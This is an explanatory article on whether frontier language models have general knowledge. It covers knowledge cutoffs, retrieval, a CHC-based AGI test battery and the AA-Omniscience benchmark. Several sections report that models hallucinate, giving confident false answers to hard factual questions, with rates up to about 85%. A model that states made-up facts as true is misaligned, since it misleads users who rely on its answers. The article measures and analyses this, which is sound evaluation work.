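# Do frontier language models have general knowledge? What they know and how they learn more

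## Two meanings of general knowledge, and how a language model comes by what it knows

In ordinary usage, general knowledge means the facts about science, history, society and everyday life that people pick up from school, reading and experience, outside any one profession. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, can answer questions across all of these fields. They learn to predict how a passage continues by training on very large amounts of text, and their ability to answer questions develops from this. People still dispute whether the best models have general knowledge, and much of the dispute is about what the phrase should mean.

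A frontier language model is one of the most capable language models available at a given time, and which models qualify changes quickly. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new frontier model from Google on 30 September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google made it generally available on 13 October, and another frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed on 10 November.

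Two people could use the same model for a week, agree on everything they observed, and still disagree about whether it has general knowledge. One asks about the Congress of Vienna, the Big Five personality traits and the last step of cellular respiration, gets good answers, and concludes that the model has more general knowledge than anyone she has met. The other tells the model on Monday that his department has a new head, then starts a new conversation on Tuesday and finds that the model doesn't know about her. He concludes that something that can't learn a name doesn't really have general knowledge.

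She is applying a breadth standard, under which a system qualifies if it knows the facts that a well-educated adult knows across many fields. He is applying an acquisition standard, under which the system must also learn new knowledge, keep it and use it as flexibly as a person does. Breadth can be judged from the system's state on the day of the test, but acquisition also depends on what happens to the system afterwards. A model may meet one part of the acquisition standard and fail another, for example by using a new fact well within seconds of meeting it but having forgotten it by the next day. Some researchers put nearly all the weight on acquisition. François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

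### Crystallised knowledge and fluid reasoning

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction when he proposed that general intelligence has two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that are new to the person solving them. Crystallised intelligence is the vocabulary, facts and habits of judgement that a person builds up through schooling and experience. Finding the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern of shapes relies mostly on the first, and explaining what "usury" means mostly on the second.

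In Cattell's account, crystallised ability grows out of fluid ability, as people apply their reasoning to school, work and the culture around them. That is why a vocabulary test can give an examiner some idea of a person's capacity to learn. Someone who knows forty thousand words must have learned them with the same mind that is now taking the test. This inference fails for a language model, because its stock of facts came from a training process that engineers ran and that ended before anyone asked the model a question. A large vocabulary is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show what the finished model can still learn.

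Cattell also tried to measure fluid ability by itself, with his Culture Fair Intelligence Test of 1949, which was meant to remove the influence of upbringing and schooling. Later scholars concluded that this is hard to do. Anyone who tests a language model on "new" problems faces the same difficulty, and it is worse because a puzzle that is new to the tester may have a near-copy in the training text.

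John Horn and John Carroll, two later psychologists, extended the scheme. Horn, a former doctoral student of Cattell's, added more broad abilities to the original pair and rejected the idea of a single general ability above them. Carroll proposed a hierarchy with a general ability at the top. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, based on many people's scores on many tests. Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines the two lines of work. It places narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory, below a smaller number of broad abilities.

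CHC theory matters here because it treats having knowledge and storing more of it as different abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory into a list of ten abilities for testing AI systems. It defines general knowledge as what is "familiar to most well-educated people" or important enough that most of them have encountered it. On-the-spot reasoning is the ability to solve novel problems that learned habits and scripts cannot solve alone. Long-term memory storage is listed separately, as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". Knowledge and storage can also separate in people, since patients with anterograde amnesia keep much of what they knew before their injury but form few lasting memories after it.

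Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. But factor analysis identifies how people differ from one another, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses may not divide along the same lines. The list is best read as a set of abilities worth testing separately, not as a description of a model's internal structure. Understanding that structure requires looking at how a model produces a fact.

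### Weights, context window and outside documents

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The model receives the text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Pretraining, the main training stage, sets the weights. They start as random numbers. The training program then runs through trillions of tokens of text, and at each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next. The penalty at each position is

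loss = −ln p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Without anyone entering facts by hand, the program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes the weight slightly in that direction.

Suppose the library in the invented town of Harrowick closes on Wednesdays, and the local newspaper and the library's website both printed this early enough to be in the training text. When training first reaches the words "The Harrowick library closes on", the model might put most of its probability on "Sundays", because many libraries close then, and only 0.05 on "Wednesdays", for a loss of about 3.0. Training then shifts the weights slightly. After enough copies and paraphrases, the probability might rise to 0.9 and the loss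 fall to about 0.1. The finished model retains a tendency, spread over many weights, to continue such sentences in a particular way, rather than a file containing the newspaper article. Every user can draw on that tendency in every conversation, and it lasts until somebody trains the model again, even if the library changes its closing day to Thursdays.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of data, altering the weights by the same kind of procedure. Customers can buy it for some models. Google Cloud, for example, made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models, on 20 November 2026. Harrowick's council could write a few hundred questions and answers about its services and use them to get a tuned version of the model. The model that everyone else uses would still answer "Sundays". A company can't simply fine-tune its model after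 every conversation, because training on new material tends to damage what a network already holds, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model can also take in a fact from its context window, without any change to its weights. The context window is the text that a model can read at once while answering, including the question, the conversation so far and any attached files. Context windows have become very large. Claude Fable 5.1's holds a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which is nearly the length of *War and Peace*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, which includes the model's own output and intermediate reasoning.

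Suppose a user types in the fact about the Harrowick library and asks whether she can return a book there on 9 December 2026. The model has to work out that the date is a Wednesday, combine that with the fact she gave, and suggest another day. This is in-context learning, the use of information or examples in the context window with no change to the weights. The term also covers learning from examples, as when someone gives a model three nouns from an invented language with their plurals and asks for the plural of a fourth.

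A little notation makes the difference plain. Write w for the weights. Without the user's sentence, the model computes

p(answer | question; w)

and with it

p(answer | sentence, question; w)

The text has changed but w has not. Fine-tuning instead replaces w with new weights and leaves the question unchanged.

Within a conversation, in-context learning can look like memory, because the earlier messages go back into the context window each time the user writes. When she starts a new conversation, her sentence is no longer in the window, and the model answers "Sundays" again. Even during the earlier conversation, another user who asked about Harrowick in a separate one would have got "Sundays".

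Retrieval brings in outside documents. (Psychologists also use the word for recall from one's own memory.) A model with access to web search writes a query, such as "Harrowick library opening hours". The search engine returns passages, the software places them in the context window, and the model answers with those passages available. The steps are much the same for a private collection of documents. Google's File Search, for example, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that items with similar meanings lie close together. The software turns the question into an embedding and fetches the stored items nearest to it.

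So an outside document can help a model only by entering its context window. When the conversation ends, the weights are unchanged, though the next search can still find the library's web page. If the council changes the closing day to Thursdays and corrects the website, the model's answer can change the same afternoon without any training. But the model has to search successfully every time, and one that gives "Sundays" a high probability may answer without searching.

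Products that offer memory across conversations can also work by retrieval. Google Cloud's Memory Bank, for example, extracts memories from conversations, stores them outside the model and fetches them later. The operator can read, edit or delete these memories, or set them to expire. A note that this user's library closes on Wednesdays would remain in a database after the conversation ended. A later answer would benefit from the note only if that conversation had access to it and the software fetched it.

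### The knowledge cutoff

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so the knowledge in them has a cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the system's summary sheet or "model card", lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. It adds that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as it does in the Gemini 3 family generally. On its release day, the model was about five months behind in its most current fields and more than a year and a half behind in others. This pattern would fit a model whose main pretraining data ended in January 2025 and whose later training added newer information unevenly.

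A single cutoff date can also mislead because a model may know less about the last months its training data cover. Anthropic therefore publishes two dates. The training data cutoff marks where the data end, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, although its training data ran to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The gap probably arises because people go on writing about an event for years after it happens. Data that end in July contain only the first reports of what happened in June, and a fact that appears only a handful of times in training has few chances to change the model's weights.

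A newer model also doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 became available to Google's cloud customers on 9 November 2026, but Anthropic lists its cutoff as June 2026, the same as for Fable 5.1. The earlier Fable 5 had a cutoff of January 2026. A Fable 5 user who wanted the events of spring 2026 in the weights had to switch to a different model, because Fable 5's weights would not change however many people mentioned those events to it.

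The cutoff is a modest defect by the breadth standard. An educated adult knows who the president is, and Hendrycks and colleagues count current affairs as part of general knowledge, but a web search will usually fill such a gap. The cutoff matters much more by the acquisition standard, because that is when the model itself stopped accumulating knowledge.

### Learning while acting

A person has no such date. A new assistant at the Harrowick library may need to hear only once, from a colleague on her first morning, that the library closes on Wednesdays. If she forgets, she turns up on Wednesday, finds the door locked, and remembers after that. She learns this on the job, with no separate stage of training. The following week she uses it to book a dentist's appointment for a Wednesday, and on a Tuesday evening she warns a reader to collect his book before she locks up. Learning the closing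 day doesn't make her French or arithmetic worse. When the closing day moves to Thursday, she may slip once or twice before she adjusts.

The comparison favours the model in some ways. She will forget most of what she reads this year, and she would do badly in many of the subjects on which a frontier model does well. She also keeps a diary. A defender of the models could argue that if a person with a diary counts as remembering her appointments, then perhaps a model with a database of notes counts as having learned what is in them, and we should judge the whole system rather than the weights alone. The argument has some force, especially for isolated facts such as names and opening hours. But a diary helps only someone who thinks to open it, and much of what people learn affects what they do without their looking anything up, as when the assistant chose a Wednesday for the dentist.

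## A human test battery that gives GPT-5 nine points for knowledge and none for storing more

Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of ten abilities in October 2025 with tests and a scoring scheme, so they could score what a model knows separately from whether it can store anything more. They wanted a testable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and defined it as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Each ability is worth ten percentage points, and a system that scores 100% would count as AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

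| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding rules in patterns; adapting when a rule changes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
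| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | hallucination; part of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning and scanning; parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, music; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |

Only one of the thirty points that separate the two models came from general knowledge. GPT-4 had most of those points already, in 2023.

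### What the nine points require

The knowledge test covers commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points each. A model gets either both commonsense points or none. To get them, it must work without search or other tools and score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and above 80% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which asks whether the behaviour in a short description is plainly wrong. Each question in both sets has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right.

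The science, social science and history scores are based on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Examiners mark them from 1 to 5, and Hendrycks and colleagues count a model as proficient in a subject if it gets a 5, unless further checks suggest it has memorised the exam. In each area, proficiency in one subject earns one point, and proficiency in two earns the full two. The science subjects are physics (where a model needs a 5 on two exams), chemistry and biology. The social science subjects are psychology, microeconomics, macroeconomics, human geography and comparative government, and the history subjects are European, US, world and art history.

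Six of the twelve subjects are enough for full marks. A system with top grades in chemistry, biology, microeconomics, macroeconomics, US history and world history would get all six points, even if it could not answer questions about Newton, Freud or Iran's Guardian Council.

A 5 is quite a high bar for a person. It often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or better among those who sat the exam, and few forty-year-olds could do that in six of these exams without preparation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a perfect total describes someone highly proficient, not merely someone with a degree. The bar is much lower for a language model, because pretraining data repeat material like school syllabuses, textbooks and revision notes many times. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five areas. Since no model can score higher than that, the test can't distinguish GPT-4's knowledge of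 history from that of a model released in late 2026, although the later model may know far more.

Some of the questions may also have been in the training data. In a LessWrong thread about the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, a commenter guessed that something like 30% of the problems came from AP sample papers from around 2014, and said it would be shocking if models hadn't trained on them several times. The same commenter gave the paper's film questions, which belong to the working-memory test, to a DeepSeek model that had no access to the films. In two of three attempts, it correctly answered one about whether a dwarf was taller than Rocket Raccoon and Thor, though that question hardly requires the film. This is a stronger objection to the printed examples than to the scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues tell testers to rephrase questions and to use similar but distinct ones. How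 thoroughly they did so for GPT-5 matters, but the table of points doesn't show it.

Culture is the only area of general knowledge where either model lost points. It is worth two points, one for current affairs and one for popular culture. To test popular culture, a tester might show a photograph and ask who it is, or play the opening of "White Christmas", stop before the last word of the line, and ask what comes next. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got one, though Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which. GPT-4 could not see or hear in their tests, so it could not use the photographs or songs. GPT-5 probably missed the popular culture point too, because the testers leave web search on for current affairs.

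The battery turns search off for commonsense, storage and hallucination, and allows it for current events. The knowledge cutoff is an obvious practical reason for the exception, but allowing search changes what the point measures. The sample questions include who the US president is and whether Russia and Ukraine are at war. A model that looks up the answers has shown that it can search and read, which a person with a phone could do without knowing anything about either country.

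At most one point of the total depends on this, but it matters more for what the nine points mean, because current affairs is the only part of the knowledge test that requires anything newer than the training data. With search on, a model can keep nine or ten points for years without learning anything, whereas with search off it would start to lose the current affairs point within months of its release, and its general knowledge score would show that its knowledge was ageing.

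### Why storage scored zero

The test of long-term memory storage gives four points for associative memory (linking things that had no previous connection), three for meaningful memory (the gist of stories, films and past conversations) and three for verbatim memory. In one task, the tester introduces several invented people, each with a name, an age, a job and a hobby, and asks which one is the botanist after "48 hours' worth of experiences". Other tasks use a 3,000-word short story, a named cipher, a limerick, a circuit diagram, and a list of 10 to 20 words, at least 90% of which the model must recall. In another, a user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and a week later asks for her body mass index without repeating her weight.

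For all three kinds of memory, the questions must come in a new session, so that the model can't reread the material in its context window, and external tools must be off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three.

Under those rules, any model with fixed weights was nearly certain to score zero, barring lucky guesses, however capable it was in other ways, because it had no notes or earlier conversation to read. The zero means that GPT-5 has no way to retain anything once its notes and searches are taken away, rather than that it retains information poorly.

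Disabling tools may not be fair, because many people use these models through products that save notes about their users, like the Memory Bank feature described earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as an example of a tool to disable, but don't say whether a product's saved notes count as another. Such notes would help with several of the tasks, since software can easily save a new body weight, a phone number, a shopping list or a preference for the Oxford comma. Voices, faces and diagrams would be harder to save, so as a rough guess, notes might earn three of the ten points.

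The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* disputes the rule itself. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search and very long context windows as workarounds that hide a missing memory, but they ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which it sometimes writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The post asks why that isn't also a workaround, since the model is using its strength in writing to compensate for weak logic. It also imagines a mind made of four separable parts, each stupid alone, and points out that a tester who disabled some of them would give an intelligent system a failing grade.

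Reasoning can be treated differently from a database of notes because a chain of reasoning comes from the model's own weights and disappears with the session, whereas the database sits outside the model and remains after the session ends. That is a reason to remove the database when testing the model, but not when testing the product. The battery also allows search for current affairs, which makes it hard to say that it tests only the model.

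An opposite objection is that the storage test may be too easy to pass. *Continual Learning*, an essay by a researcher, distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, which would mean refining what the system already represents, generalising across tasks and adapting as the world changes. A system with a good notebook could recite the limerick, name the botanist and apply the cipher without getting better at anything else. The body-mass question comes closest to what the new library assistant did when she booked her dentist for a Wednesday, because the user never asks for the stored fact, but the model still only has to put a number into a formula it already knows. Full marks for storage would therefore meet the part of the acquisition standard about keeping new knowledge, but leave open whether the system uses that knowledge as flexibly as a person does.

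### Four points for not making things up

The battery has a separate item for retrieval, the ability to access what is already in long-term memory. Six points are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, and both models scored four. The other four points are for avoiding hallucinations (false statements given as fact), and both models scored zero.

The examples include questions with a false premise, such as one asking which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, which he never fought. The numerical test is SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions from OpenAI, on which a model must keep its hallucination rate below 5% without any tools. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions, and that Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, though still more than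 people do. Adam Khoja also co-authored the test battery paper.

The threshold is strange because a model that cut its rate from 30% to 6% would still get no points, while a model that declined to answer every question would have a rate of zero and pass. The false-premise questions guard a little against declining everything, since a good answer to the Napoleon question has to say what is wrong with it.

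It also matters that these four points are scored separately from general knowledge. An adult who knew a great deal but invented answers to nearly a third of the hard questions she was asked would soon lose her reputation for being knowledgeable, but her knowledge score under this mark scheme would be unchanged. GPT-5's nine out of ten shows that it can answer a wide range of ordinary educational questions correctly, but doesn't measure whether to believe its answers to obscure ones.

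### How far to trust the marks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the battery as a collection of task specifications, not a fixed dataset, and say that anyone can grade a model by hand. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it has no answer key for companies to train on, and testers can use better questions as they appear. But two careful people might give the same model different scores, which the paper accepts. *Continual Learning* remarks on how little detail the paper gives about how individual abilities are scored. GPT-5's total score was originally 58%, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, but is 57% in the current version of the paper.

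A one-point difference hardly matters, and hand grading is less of a concern for the knowledge and storage scores than for the others. Other people can repeat an AP exam or a run of PIQA, and no one has to use judgment to give the zero for storage. The scores in the middle of the table are less reliable because someone has to decide whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or a diagram of an elephant is good enough.

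CHC theory supports the marks less than it may seem to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory from later decisions about which tests to adapt for AI, how to weight them, and what total to certify as AGI. A century of research on human abilities doesn't establish whether two AP subjects are enough, or whether knowledge should count as much as speed. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because they didn't know which ones matter most in an AI system, and they say that other weightings could be reasonable.

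### One zero among ten scores

The total is a plain average, so GPT-5's perfect marks in mathematics partly make up for its zero for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that they shouldn't, because general intelligence requires enough of every ability, and a system that reasons brilliantly but remembers nothing doesn't meet that standard.

The alternative uses a family of averages. Write each score as a fraction s of full marks, and for a chosen number p compute

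M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores drag the result down more and more. At p = 0 the formula's limit is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's current profile gives

ordinary average = (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.57

geometric mean = (0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

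A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one in a million. The geometric mean is then about 15%. (The published figure is 16% because Fourati started from the earlier total of 58%.) The final measure averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a 90% total and a zero for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati's measure would give that system, with perfect marks in the other nine abilities, about 38%. That seems about right as a warning, but it is hard to defend as a measurement because it depends so much on the floor used in place of zero. Suppose the floor were 1% instead of one in a million, on the grounds that a ten-point test can't detect anything smaller. GPT-5's geometric mean would rise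 from 15% to 39%, and the final measure from about 23% (on the current profile) to 36%, without any change in GPT-5 itself.

Fourati also considers an imaginary successor whose storage score rises from 0 to 30% while its other scores stay the same. On the current profile, this raises the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. Thirty per cent is three points, roughly what a notes feature might earn. So by the geometric mean, GPT-5 could look about a sixth of the way to general intelligence or more than halfway there, depending on whether the tester leaves the notes feature on.

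The same arithmetic gives an odd result for general knowledge. A geometric mean of the five knowledge areas gives GPT-5 a reasonable 87%, but gives GPT-4 only 6% because it scored zero for culture. GPT-4 got full marks in commonsense, science, social science and history, so 6% is not a useful estimate of how its knowledge compares with an educated adult's.

Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentages have different units, and with a harder or easier set of puzzles the scores would not have been so close.

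The better argument is that people's abilities depend on one another, so people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and a gap in one holds back the rest. It is unclear how far this applies to models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in models' scores in 2023–2024, and 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. If models' abilities are becoming less correlated, a high score in one predicts the others less well than it would in a person, and any single total is less informative about the model. For the question of general knowledge, the two scores that matter are the nine for knowledge and the zero for storing more, and averaging them hides the difference.

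### Since GPT-5

GPT-5 is now old for a frontier model, and its score of 57% doesn't describe the models on sale today. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers have kept using the old scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its scores from the 2025 paper. GPT-5 had already reached the caps in mathematics and reading, so any rise since then must have come from the other abilities, especially vision, hearing, hallucination and memory.

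After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither offered a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence, while others had gone untested. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the 2025 definition and a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the new model impressive, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its success on a well-known reasoning benchmark was not proof of AGI.

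In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues said a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year is over, and on a strict reading of their rules the prediction held. A model with fixed weights and no notes gets zero for storage, so it can't score above 90%, and frontier models still have a knowledge cutoff and weights that don't change during use. But the prediction was a safe one, because a model that fails any one of several dozen small tests can't reach 100%.

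Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including hallucination, but think storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later said that newer models had made him more confident. A score above 95% would require more than half of the storage points.

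*Continual Learning* argues that nobody can predict when this will be solved, because storage scores show no upward trend to extrapolate. The scores do lack a trend, but they are a poor guide to whether a solution is near or far. Both models have fixed weights, and they would have scored zero whether researchers were decades from a solution or a few months from one.

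## Factual questions at the limit of what models know: AA-Omniscience

GPT-4 already had full marks in four of the five areas of Hendrycks and colleagues' knowledge test in 2023, so comparing later models' knowledge requires harder questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a harder set in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another asks which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

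The models get no search engine, documents or other tools, so their answers have to come from the weights. Even systems that can search the web need some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP in which the letters clearly stand for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and fetch the wrong pages. And a model that doesn't recognise a gap in its knowledge may not search at all, as with the closing day of the Harrowick library.

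### How the questions are written and marked

An AI agent wrote the questions, and people reviewed its work. The agent took facts from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and turned each into a question with a short, exact answer. It then revised or discarded the bad questions. The Privy Council question originally asked only which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. That had more than one right answer, so the agent added the court and the year. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tested familiarity with a particular page rather than with Python.

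Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many leading companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. If the models of 2025 had known twice as much law, this filter would have let through harder law questions, and the scores might have been much the same. The scores are therefore better for comparing models with one another, and a score of 39% doesn't mean that a model knows 39% of what experts know.

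A second model marks the answers. For the coal coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it lacks the decimal place, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the tested model responds that it isn't certain without checking a source, the marker records the question as not attempted. Every tested model is told beforehand that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining (declining to answer) is better than being wrong.

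Two formulas turn these marks into scores:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Partial answers and abstentions neither add nor subtract points.

According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model from late 2025, had an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above that of xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 got 39% right, so Gemini got about 53%. An index of 13 means it got about 40% wrong, which leaves 7% for abstentions and partial answers. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 85%, because it gave false answers to about 40 of the 47 questions in every hundred that it didn't answer correctly.

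This number means that when the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one anyway 85% of the time. Most of the answers it gave were true. GPT-5's rate was 81%, which can't be compared directly with the 30% or so that Khoja and Hiscott reported for it on SimpleQA, because they counted false answers as a share of all the questions. Counted that way, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of AA-Omniscience.

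### From 39% to 79% in a year

The table gives scores for several models, at their higher reasoning settings where they have them. Some figures are calculated from published ones: the shares of wrong answers and abstentions, the indexes for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2. Because of rounding, that hallucination rate could be off by several points and the other calculated figures by about one.

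| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 85% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |
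| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

When the benchmark came out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. No company's models led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

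Accuracy then rose quickly on the same version of the test, to about 53% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 63% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and an index of 67.

That last figure comes from a different set of questions. For version 1.1, introduced in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy and those it had published, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The new set has 3,000 questions. Models scored an average of two points lower on its index, with a median drop of 0.6, so an easier test can't explain the rise from 39% to 79%.

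Some models' scores changed more than the average did. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the first version to 4% on the second, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Some of the Argon answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the questions were faulty. A model that rarely answers when it is unsure would have a larger share of its errors on such questions, so fixing them would help it most. Whatever the cause, a ten-point difference in hallucination rate between two versions of the test is poor evidence that a model has changed.

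Leaked questions may also have inflated scores, because Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the original 6,000 and later models could have trained on them. Version 1.1 drops those 600 and comes with a new public sample. At launch, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. This shows that the new sample is representative, as the company intended, but it can't yet show much about leakage because the models had had no time to train on the sample.

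Even models that do very well on hard problems are relatively weak on obscure facts. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question refinement of the expert-level academic test Humanity's Last Exam, is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. The two halves may not be equally hard for people, so this doesn't prove that the models are better at reasoning than at recalling facts. But reasoning for longer doesn't help much when a model lacks a fact. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 77% on AA-Omniscience at its "high" reasoning setting and 79% at its maximum.

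### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can raise its index by getting more questions right or by giving fewer wrong answers, and a model that does one doesn't always do the other. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku knew less than half as many answers as GPT-5 but had a slightly better index because it abstained much more often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported nearly equal indexes for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, although the share of questions Astra answered correctly was 13 percentage points higher.

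Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ in the same way. On every hundred questions, Fable gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports these results for Carbon with high reasoning, along with a hallucination rate of 11%. The current leaderboard also lists Carbon at its medium setting, with a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. That rate shouldn't be paired with the 58% accuracy, which is for the high setting.

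If Carbon declined every question it now gets wrong, its index would be 58, still well below Fable's 67, because declining can't make up for facts that a model doesn't have. If Fable did the same, its index would rise to 79, so guessing less can also raise the index a good deal.

The hallucination rates, 57% for Fable and 11% for Carbon, exaggerate the difference that a user would notice. About 13% of the answers Fable gives to these questions are wrong, compared with 7 or 8% of Carbon's. The hallucination rates differ more because they exclude the questions each model answered correctly. Fable's rate is based on the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly and Carbon's on 42%, and Fable's are probably harder on average. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models fail.

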